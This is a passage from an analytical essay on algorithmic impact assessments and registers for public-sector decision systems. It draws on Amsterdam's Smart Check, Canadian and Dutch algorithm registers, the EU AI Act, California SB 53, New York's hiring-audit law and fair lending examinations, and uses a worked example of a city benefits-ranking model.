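If nobody can refuse the system, an assessment can only advise on how to introduce it. The people who ordered the system have already decided to have it, and claimants who object to the whole idea can't change that decision. On this view, such an exercise is a design review, and calling it an impact assessment misleads the public. Canada's questionnaire comes close to being a design review, because no score on it leads to a refusal. Even a Level IV system only goes to a higher authority for approval. That authority can refuse it, however, so the procedure as a whole counts as an impact assessment.

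Defenders reply that assessments are useful mainly because they lead to redesign. Most plans can be fixed, and a team that removes school records or keeps paying claimants has helped people without rejecting the project. Counting refusals would also miss the projects that officials drop after a first conversation with the lawyers. Smart Check partly supports this reply, since the model that reached the pilot was better than the first one in several respects.

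But the same case shows why redesign needs the threat of refusal. The team corrected the bias against migrants because the project would otherwise have ended. Redesign also could not resolve the objection of the Participation Council, which wanted no such system and had asked the city to stop twenty months before it did. An assessment process must be able to end in refusal to count as an assessment, though it may be sound even if it rarely does.

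The power to refuse is most useful early. Amsterdam's council members heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work. Council member Elisabeth IJmker felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it. The regional court of audit urged the city's executive to decide for itself whether an algorithm was fair. In its reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), written between the pilot and the decision to stop, the executive agreed that high-risk algorithms would in future need its approval.

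### Reopening the assessment

Approval covers the system that the assessor examined, in the use the assessor examined. The city should settle in advance what will reopen the file:

| Event | In the benefits example | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier retrains the ranking on other cities' files | Error rates by group, on the same closed files as before |
| New data | The city adds energy bills | Checks for proxies, privacy and legal power |
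| New group or use | The housing office wants the ranking too | The full assessment, with housing tenants on the panel |
| Complaints | Several families misunderstand the same letter | Interviews with claimants, then the letter |
| Incident | A software fault stops 60 payments overnight | Restore the payments, suspend the model, find out which safeguard failed |
| A year without any of these | Nothing seems to have changed | Comparison of the forecast with the year's results |

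Chance can set off a numerical trigger. The retrained model wrongly flags 216 minority claimants a year, or 18 in an average month. If the trigger is 25 in a month, chance alone will set it off about once a year, and staff may start to ignore it. A trigger of 75 in a quarter is more reliable because chance would almost never set it off, but it reacts more slowly, which is a reason to treat serious incidents and complaints separately.

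In Canada, a significant modification may require new privacy, security and legal checks as well as a new Algorithmic Impact Assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at Level III or IV, have many clients or operate in fast-changing conditions. The 2024 proposal would add a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and every time staff overrule the system, and to correct the problems these reveal. The responsible assistant deputy minister must ensure that the review happens, and the Secretariat oversees compliance across departments.

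A city usually has no such overseer, and follow-up is easy to neglect. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) summarises an investigation by the city's court of audit, which found that Utrecht had a policy for responsible algorithms but mostly did not follow up or monitor their risks. The auditors recommended more central control and ethics assessments that are less optional. They also found that the city council received only general information about algorithms, which makes it hard for councillors to notice an overdue review.

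The simplest remedy is to let the approval expire. The alderman in the benefits example could approve the model until 1 March 2029, after which the city would return to the random draw unless someone renewed the approval. The city's auditor would keep a list of expiry dates and tell the council when one had passed. The benefits department would have a reason to start the review in time, because it would lose the model without one.

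## Publishing the results

Once the alderman has signed, the city in the benefits example has a file of perhaps a hundred pages. Outsiders want it for different reasons, and few want all of it.

A claimant under investigation needs a letter telling her that a model ranked her claim, which facts put it near the top, whether her payment continues, and whom to call if the facts are wrong. The city has to send her this information because she is unlikely to look for it in a public register. According to a motion in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the data protection authority's view is that public bodies may select people by algorithm only if those people can know enough about the selection. The authority also requires that public bodies check regularly for discrimination, that humans are meaningfully involved, and that selection doesn't automatically have other significant consequences.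 The city's original plan, which stopped payment as soon as the office opened a file, would fail that last condition however much the city published.

Journalists and campaigners need error rates, dates, version numbers and the assessment itself to compare organisations and check claims. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), written for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, used the national register and other sources to examine how the ten largest Dutch municipalities follow data protection law when they use algorithms.

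A regulator needs the parts that nobody else may see, such as the supplier's test reports, and the power to ask for more. Another city considering the same model wants to know what it cost and what went wrong. Canada's government released its federal AI register in November 2025 largely for this last kind of reader, saying it would reduce duplicated work and help departments find efficiencies. A register for colleagues in government can simply describe the tools, but claimants also need an explanation of what happens to people.

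### What governments publish

| Instrument | Systems | What a reader gets | How much of the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, AIA results | Those under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The department's answers and score | The whole questionnaire |
| Canada, federal AI register | AI in use or development at the departments that report it | Purpose, users, data, developer and status | None; the AIA is a separate record |
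| Netherlands, Algorithm Register | Public bodies' algorithms, with priority for those that matter most to people | A description in a standard format | Usually just the names of the assessments |
| UK, Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or deal with the public directly | A short summary and a longer technical record | A description of the main risks and the assessments |
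| US, federal AI inventories | Most uses by civilian agencies | One line per use in a yearly list | Whether the agency has completed one |
| EU database | High-risk systems that public bodies use, from December 2027 | Which body uses which product | A summary of the FRIA and DPIA |

Canada's AIA results are the most useful to a critic because they include the answers. A reader can see, for example, that the employment department used one paragraph to answer six questions. The American inventories cover far more systems, with more than 1,700 uses in the 2024 round, but a line confirming that an assessment exists gives a reader nothing to check. Britain made its standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later found that only 33 records were public in January 2025.

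The Dutch Algorithm Register has grown quickly. Its *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 and 1,421 in April 2026, and 513 affiliated organisations by June. The interior ministry encourages public bodies to publish their FRAIAs through the register, according to a letter to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house. Many entries contain much less than a full assessment. One entry, about the banks that trade Dutch government bonds, is in the category "impactful algorithms", but its impact assessment field reads only "Field not filled in".

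In the EU, the deployer sends the completed FRIA template to the market surveillance authority and has no general duty to publish it. Public authorities must also register their use of an Annex III system in the EU database, with a summary of the FRIA's findings and of any DPIA. The 2026 amendment did not change where the FRIA is sent but postponed it, so these summaries need not appear before December 2027. Registrations for policing, migration and border control go in a non-public part of the database and include no summary.

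The Act doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. The city could write that it "identified risks to equal treatment and took appropriate measures", which would give a council member nothing to ask about, or it could write that about 720 people with correct claims will face an investigation each year.

Private deployers don't have to register. A bank, for example, only has to send its FRIA to the authority. An applicant who is refused a loan can look up the scoring product in the database only because its provider has to register it. The database won't show that her bank uses the product, although the Act requires the bank to tell her.

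### What AI developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets separate duties for developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report with each new model that covers matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. In each model report, they must summarize their risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played. These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents to the same office, usually within 15 days.

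The EU relies more on confidential reporting. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to give technical information to companies that build on their models. Providers can sign the July 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories also prepare technical documentation that the AI Office can request. Those whose models could pose systemic risks send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and can leave out sensitive information.

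California therefore gives journalists more to read, while the AI Office can see details that companies would not publish. The city would learn little about its claimants from either arrangement. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even 720 families each losing two months' benefit would fall far below that threshold. Companies that build on a model receive more useful documentation, and the city should ask its supplier to pass on the relevant parts.

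### What researchers found in the registers

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 systems in Canada's federal AI register, which come from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. The researchers counted the standard answers, then read the descriptions for information about the technology, the surrounding bureaucracy and staff judgement.

They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, a label based on who operates a system regardless of whom it affects. The benefits ranking would also count as internal, because only officials would use it. About a fifth of the systems used personal information, and nearly a quarter of the entries didn't specify their data. One border agency tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, uses 28 banks of personal information.

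Some entries indicate uncertainty by describing a system as a pilot or an experiment. Others emphasize accuracy and reliability, even for tasks where mistakes are likely. The entry for a tool that checks identity documents mentions verification "when certain criteria are met" but doesn't mention blurred images or new kinds of forgery. Many entries don't mention error. They rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output or what staff do when they disagree with it.

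Das and colleagues relied on their own reading of the descriptions and did not calculate how often they agreed on the coding. Their study shows that citizens can seldom find out from the register how officials handle a doubtful result. This doesn't mean that staff lack training, because a department may train people well without mentioning it in a short entry. The remedy is to ask departments directly, since few will volunteer the information in a field headed "description".

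In the Netherlands, de Troya and colleagues tested how much an informed reader could learn from one register entry. The entry described Avola, the welfare tool whose FRAIA did not involve citizens. Avola applies the rules of welfare law to an application, and a caseworker makes the decision. Eight people from the municipality, ombudsman offices and civil society groups took part, and six of them attended one of two three-hour mapping workshops. These six started from a map of the system that the researchers had drawn mainly from the register entry, then added missing parts and wrote questions beside the unclear ones.

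The entry said only "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes" about assessments. The civil society staff wanted to know who had taken part, when, and whether the assessments covered the version in use. They also couldn't tell how the municipality handled complaints in practice. An ombudsman's researcher thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", because an ombudsman cares more about what happened to the citizen than about how the system works.

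The researchers then read the FRAIA with the municipality's cooperation. They found no evidence of a rights violation, but the answer about errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. According to the FRAIA, error metrics were not tracked. The supplier may have evaluated the tool rigorously, but the document doesn't report it. In this case, "Yes" stood for an assessment that gave no figure for how often the tool was wrong. The comparison with the FRAIA doesn't depend on the size of the group, but the workshops don't establish what claimants would want from a register, because six people can't represent the public and no claimant took part.

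The Dutch government's internal auditor, the Auditdienst Rijk, found similar gaps in a larger sample. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) describes the auditor's October 2026 review of 37 entries from ten national organisations. Administrative details were almost always in order, but the substantive answers mostly did not follow the publication standard. Under "considerations", organisations listed almost only advantages. The impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the descriptions.

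Half of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two called this a blind spot. It was also sometimes unclear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm. The sample covers a small part of the register and includes no municipalities, but municipalities use the same form and buy much of their software. The city in the benefits example could easily leave its ranking out of the register, because the city and the developer might each assume that the other would register it.

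Although readers of a public register can notice a blank field in an entry, they cannot tell from the register that an algorithm is missing. *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (Dagblad010, 5 December 2026) relayed a report by the newspaper de Volkskrant about the Dutch benefits agency, which now administers the childcare benefit at the centre of the earlier scandal. The agency had not registered an algorithm it has used since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of money and to offer them help. In May 2025 the national audit office had warned that the agency could use what parents told their helpers for other purposes, and found that fraud investigators could read the helpers' notes. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, so the algorithm may well have done good, but those parents still had a strong interest in knowing who could read the notes.

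### Reasons for withholding information

An organisation may reasonably withhold information that could let people game the system, attackers break into it, competitors copy it or readers recognise individuals. But these reasons apply to particular facts and hardly ever justify withholding a whole assessment.

Investigators have reason to worry that people will game a model once its details are published. The Dutch consumer and market regulator, ACM, had 15 algorithms in the register in February 2026, some described only in broad terms. ACM leaves out sources and specific methods where these could undermine its oversight, according to Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026). In the benefits example, suppose the model treats a round figure for rent as suspicious. If the city publishes this, someone who invents a rent will write €487 instead of €500.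 The city can withhold that variable, the weights and the score a claim needs to reach the top 1,000. It can still publish that the model uses the number of children, which a claimant can't easily change, and the error rates for different groups, which wouldn't help anyone cheat.

The city could publish the withheld details when it stops using the model, unless the next version also relies on them. Meanwhile, it can look for signs that the details have leaked, such as a sudden fall in the share of claims that list rent as a round number.

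The Dutch state withheld the risk model of SyRI, a system that combined government data to find possible fraud, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. A city that withholds everything to prevent people from gaming its system therefore also takes a legal risk.

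Security justifies withholding less than people often suppose. An attacker could use server addresses, account permissions or details of an unrepaired fault to read or alter claims, so the city should keep these private. It can describe a fault after repairing it. The city should publish the version number of the ranking model, because nobody can tell whether the assessment still applies without it, and an attacker gains little from knowing it.

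Trade secrets may cover the supplier's training method and the exact weights. They don't normally cover what the city finds when it tests the model on its own closed files, unless the city has signed away its rights to those findings. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian woman was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company had used her data in an automated credit check, after which she was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation, so the supplier of the ranking can't settle the matter by marking its test report confidential.

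Privacy matters most when numbers are small. If only twelve claimants speak a certain language and the model wrongly flags one, neighbours may be able to work out who it was. The city can reduce this risk by combining several years or several small groups. A minority that files 3,000 claims does not need this protection, but readers may take a high rate of wrong flags as evidence of dishonesty. The city should therefore state beside the rate that the minority and other claimants make serious errors in their claims equally often.

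Where facts have to stay private, the city could let vetted researchers work with the model's weights and pseudonymised files on the city's own computers. They could publish their conclusions after someone checks that no claimant is recognisable. The regional court of audit should choose the researchers, because the city might prefer friendly ones. Amsterdam took a simpler approach, in which its officials ran journalists' tests on the Smart Check data and returned only the totals.

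California's SB 53 has a rule that public bodies could adopt. A developer may remove trade secrets or security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the complete version for five years. Under a similar rule, a city couldn't withhold twenty pages of an assessment just because one variable is sensitive.

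### Appearance and discipline

Das and colleagues warn that registers can become a performance of compliance, offering "visibility without contestability". A claimant can read that the city uses a ranking and still have no way to challenge it. De Troya and colleagues cite auditors in Rotterdam who found it unclear whom that city's register was supposed to inform. On this view, a register may do harm, because officials can point to it when someone asks for an explanation.

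People who run registers say that registration also benefits the organisations doing it. At the regulator ACM, it forced staff to decide what counted as an algorithm, and ACM then updated and expanded its internal list. Lisette Kalshoven of Amsterdam's digital rights team said in Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) that openness pushes an organisation "to stay critical" of itself. In a 2025 study quoted by de Troya and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen calls this a "disciplinary effect" and describes registration as a "meaningful box-ticking exercise".

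The accounts from ACM and Amsterdam appear on a government website that promotes the register, and both organisations chose to join early. Still, ACM's expanded list is a concrete result. It is also consistent with the criticism, because staff can learn a lot from preparing an entry even if the entry tells outsiders very little.

The register imposes less discipline if organisations can give empty answers without consequence, and the auditor's sample suggests that they often can. A simple change would be to require either the date of a completed assessment and a link to it, or the words "not done" and a reason, instead of allowing blank fields. An official who has to type "not done" under the organisation's name may ask a colleague to do the assessment first. The register's staff could also send back entries that list no disadvantages.

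Smaller organisations will need help with this. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, says they lag behind more often because they have limited capacity to manage the technology as well as use it. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, a project group at the Dutch justice ministry helps the ministry's organisations write entries at B1 level, for readers who can follow ordinary texts on familiar subjects.

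Claimants can use a perfect entry to find out who has the power to stop the model, what that person knew and when the permission runs out. That is enough to start a complaint or a council debate, but it doesn't give claimants the power to stop the model themselves.

### A model entry

The entry below describes the city's retrained model. The city publishes the entry before the launch, links to it from every investigation letter and updates it whenever the facts change. The entry's figures can also go into the summary for the EU database.

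| Field | Published text |
|---|---|
| What the model does | It ranks about 10,000 benefit claims a year by how likely they are to contain a serious error. We send the top 1,000 to an investigator |
| What this means for you | If we investigate your claim, we keep paying you. We stop only when an investigator has written down evidence of a serious error. Our letter explains why we picked your claim |
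| Who decides | An investigator reads your file and can close it without asking a manager. A colleague checks fifty files a month |
| Version and dates | Version 2, in use from 1 March 2028. Permission ends on 1 March 2029 unless the alderman renews it |
| Supplier | The company's name, the price and a link to the contract |
| Information about you | Your income, household, housing costs and earlier claims. We do not use your nationality, past addresses or school records |
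| Benefits | We expect to find 280 of about 500 serious errors a year. A random check of the same size would find about 50 |
| Disadvantages | About 720 people a year with correct claims will face an investigation. We will miss about 220 serious errors. If we overpay you during an investigation, you may have to repay more |
| Differences between groups | In our test, the model wrongly picked about 7.6% of correct claims from the city's largest minority group, and the same share from everyone else. We tested only 1,000 files, so the real rates could differ by almost four percentage points. Both groups make serious errors equally often |
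| What we changed | Version 1 wrongly picked correct claims from the minority group more than twice as often as others. We rejected it and had the model retrained without past addresses |
| Assessments | DPIA, November 2027, and FRIA, January 2028, both for version 2. Links to both documents, with the roles of everyone who took part |
| Where we disagreed | Our project team rated the harm of a wrongful investigation as "high". The claimants' panel rated it "very high". Both sets of reasons are in the FRIA |
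| Who is responsible | The head of benefits runs the system. The alderman for social affairs accepted the remaining risk on 15 February 2028 |
| If you disagree | Call or visit the benefits desk. We correct a wrongly stopped payment within two days. You can also go to the ombudsman, the data protection authority or a court |
| What we have withheld | The weights, the cut-off score and two variables that people could change to avoid a check. The regional court of audit has seen them. We will review this decision when version 2 goes out of use |
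| Next results | Every three months: investigations, wrongly picked claims by group, stopped payments and complaints |

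## What evidence there is that required documentation and disclosure work

The city would need several days to write and check an entry like that one. For the effort to spare anyone a wrongful investigation, six things have to happen:

1. The duty produces documents. The city writes the FRIA and publishes the entry.
2. The documents are accurate. About 720 people with correct claims face an investigation each year, and not 900.
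3. Someone reads them, for instance a council member.
4. The reader can act. The council can make the alderman explain the number, or refuse to pay for the model.
5. Conduct changes. The city investigates fewer people, or goes on paying them meanwhile.
6. Harm falls. Fewer families miss the rent.

If each of the six steps worked four times out of five, independently of the others, all six would work about a quarter of the time. The real odds may be better, because the first step can lead directly to the fifth. An official who has to type "720 people" may change the plan before any outsider reads that number. Dutch officials claim this benefit for their register.

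In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the American law professor Andrew Selbst writes that assessments should make developers think about social effects while they can still change the design, and create records from which policymakers and the public can learn. He argues that both purposes are at risk because only the developer knows the system well enough to assess it, so any law leaves the developer a lot of discretion. A company worried about lawsuits and profits can use that discretion to examine the system less carefully and record less. Selbst expects early reflection to suffer more, because it takes sincere effort, whereas policymakers can still learn something from incomplete records.

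### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit, which is much narrower than an impact assessment, but researchers have been able to study its disclosure duty on private employers for more than three years. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year, information about that audit is public, and candidates have been notified.

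The auditor, who must be independent of the employer, calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to an interview, the women's ratio is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign under the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

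Five months after the law took effect in July 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3%).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor or using it to overrule people. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. An outsider can't distinguish an employer that uses no such tool from one that commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this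 situation, in which researchers can count the employers that complied but not those that failed to.

Employers with bad results have good reason not to disclose them. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost a company far more.

Many of the audits that employers published are unreliable. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Missing data can hide a disparity between groups. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. If the tool also scored 50 people whose sex wasn't recorded, and all 50 were women who failed to advance, the true ratio would be 0.6.

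Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked such data. On the same extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unrecorded applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

Other audits had little connection to actual hiring. About one report in six used test data instead of data from real applicants, and some of those used randomly generated scores. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

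Even so, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the more reassuring figure from the earlier study, in which 96% of individual ratios were above that level. A report with twenty ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, would probably contain at least one ratio that low.

Employers must also renew the audit every year while they use the tool. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, 13 were followed by a new one in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. Some employers that published a new audit put it at the old web address, which removed the previous one.

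Both studies are based on counting and reading public documents, so they can't show how many employers should have published an audit or whether hiring became fairer. Poor documents are also common outside New York, as the American suppliers' fact sheets and the Canadian and Dutch registers showed. But Selbst was right that people can learn from bad records. Gerchick and colleagues used these audits to develop ten recommendations for future laws, including a central public archive and a version number for every tool.

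Job applicants were supposed to be among the main readers of the notices and audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the study of 391 employers that the organisation helped to carry out, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them. Employers put them in different parts of their websites, and Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours searching. An applicant who does find an audit can do little with it. Few people who need a job will turn one down over an impact ratio of 0.78, and the employer doesn't have to offer a human alternative unless another law requires one. Nobody publishes the biases of the human recruiters for comparison.

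### Enforcement

A regulator can do more with a document than an applicant can, if it reads the document carefully. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department.

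One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), reports two real complaints in two years.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Receiving only two complaints is weak support for that view, because the helpline misdirects three in four callers and many applicants can't know that software ranked them. The department also cited a lack of resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would benefit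 from it.

The Comptroller's review tested an agency's files and telephone lines, so it can't show that better enforcement would have made hiring fairer. The 17 problems are only potential violations. Wright and colleagues understood that the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller found that it has this power but rarely uses it.

Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has led the department since early 2026, and algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. If the department starts to fine employers that publish nothing, researchers could compare the number of audits before and after.

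The city has similar trouble with its own systems. City & State (2026) reported in August that the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on its use of AI, and that it relied on agencies to report their own tools.

The gap between rules and practice is large in much of the world. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. In total, 126 governments had committed to responsible AI. But where a framework was in force, researchers found evidence that the government was implementing it in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South. Fewer than one in five countries require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, and 28 have an independent oversight body.

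The index rates national policies on the evidence researchers could find, and does not examine any AI system. Its figures may understate what a government has implemented if little of the evidence is public, and they don't show whether a well-documented framework protected anyone. They are therefore a reason to ask which office enforces a country's AI law and how many people work there, even when the law looks impressive.

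### Companies named in public

Publicity did seem to change conduct in one well-known case. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and they named the companies. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same test again and added two companies that the first audit had left out. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives the results:

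| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Chance can't explain falls this large, since the set contained about 270 photographs of darker-skinned women. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker because they weren't tested the first time and may also have improved, from an even worse start. The named companies also knew which kind of test they had failed and could prepare for it, so their products may have improved less on other photographs.

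Amazon disputed the findings, saying the test did not reflect how its customers used the product. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, then indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. Two years later, Microsoft said it would retire the feature that guessed people's sex. The audits had given critics of face recognition much of their evidence, but the companies made the 2020 decisions during the protests, so nobody can say how much the audits contributed.

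This is weak evidence at best for required assessments, because no law required the audits and the companies did not write them. Outsiders chose the test, applied it to every company and published the results side by side, so a journalist could see at once who had done worst. Local Law 144 also leads to published figures for named companies, but each employer chooses its own data and publishes its own audit somewhere on its own website. A city could create some of the same pressure as *Gender Shades* by testing competing suppliers on the same closed files and publishing the comparison.

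### Lenders and their examiners

American banks have tested lending models for discrimination for decades, under laws that regulators enforce through routine visits. Examiners look for evidence of discrimination even when no one has complained, which is unusual. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how this works for *The Fair Lending Model*.

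Every interviewee at an institution under these laws described a dedicated fair lending team. The team typically sorts models by how directly they affect customers. It looks for proxies for race and other protected characteristics, and it compares outcomes between groups for the riskiest models. If it finds a gap, it usually looks for another model that predicts almost as well with a smaller gap. Most teams do this by removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those whose performance is within 1 or 2% of the best.

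Interviewees said regulators' examinations were a much bigger reason for this work than lawsuits. A lawyer at one institution said the staff worried more about regulators "because we go through fair lending exams all the time", and that without the legal risk they wouldn't do the review at all. An outside supplier who knew the insurance business said they had not seen any testing there, where regular testing was not required.

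An engineer reported that firms tested mainly for discrimination by race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other groups.

Testing also changes lending less than it might, because the business side decides whether to use the fairer model. Some firms accept no loss of accuracy, though one supplier said these firms may let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5% as it ages before they retrain it. Many firms don't allow the people who build models to see the test results, because they fear the builders would use race directly. One engineer described model builders who were told to change a model but couldn't find out what was wrong with it.

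Many interviewees described work that consisted largely of justifying a gap to the regulator. One lawyer said their bank often skipped statistical testing if a model used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could defend common practice. An engineer said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of the search for a fairer model.

The study is good evidence that regular inspection leads lenders to set up teams, run tests and keep records, and sometimes to use a fairer model. It did not measure lending itself, so it can't show how much discrimination fell. Black and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and referrals, included nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and warn that people may have described their own work too favorably. The study also had no comparison group, so its contrast with firms not covered by these laws relies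 on earlier research and on what interviewees had seen.

The interviews also took place before federal policy changed. The federal consumer finance regulator has since said that it will not open bias examinations based on statistical evidence alone. Its main lending rule also no longer bans practices that disadvantage a group without a business justification, although courts have consistently read the underlying statute as banning them. If lenders now cut back their testing, that would be better evidence of supervision's effect than any interview.

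The lending study suggests that the most important reader of an AI assessment may be an examiner rather than the public. Fair lending examinations are confidential, so outsiders see hardly any of these documents, but lenders prepare them carefully because an examiner will ask about them. The EU's market surveillance authorities could play the same role for FRIAs. A deployer will probably write a better FRIA if it expects a visit from the authority than if it expects only a confirmation of receipt.

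### What record-keeping does to an organisation

Record-keeping duties can also change work in unintended ways. *Accountability Capture* takes its central idea from Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that before a computer can track people's work, somebody has to reorganise the work into units the computer can record. The workers then adapt to what it records. For example, some employers count how often staff tap an entry card at the office, and some staff have responded by tapping in and leaving. Amazon then began to count only visits of at least two hours.

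The 2025 study surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 thought the change was for the better. Some described colleagues who had become more careful with customers' details. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or avoid the record-keeping. One had seen people make "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (performance targets) and then reverse the changes after the audit.

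Such records are worse than none, because they mislead readers who trust them. In the benefits example, the city promises to correct a wrongly stopped payment within two days of a complaint. Staff who can't manage that might log a complaint as an enquiry until they have time for it, and the quarterly figures would then show every deadline met. The city's auditor could catch this by ringing twenty people whose contacts were logged as enquiries and asking what they had wanted.

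The respondents came from an online survey platform, and most had five years' experience or less. They reported their own impressions, and the study did not compare organisations with and without record-keeping duties. Most of their records were not impact assessments. The most common reason for keeping them, cited by 74%, was to monitor or improve the system's performance. The survey therefore shows that evasion happens and that many staff find record-keeping useful, but it does not measure how often an AI assessment duty would lead to either.

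### Environmental statements and restaurant grades

The environmental impact statement, the model for AI assessments, has existed since 1970. Every US federal agency had to start preparing these statements at the same time, so researchers have never been able to compare agencies that had this duty with similar agencies that did not.

In 1987 Paul Culhane and colleagues published a study that compared 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements with what had happened. Few forecasts were plainly wrong, but many were too vague to be called right. A forecast of "some increase in traffic" is hard to disprove, and so is a claim of "minimal risk" in a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

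An agency whose statement accurately describes the damage an action would cause does not have to prevent that damage and may still go ahead. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

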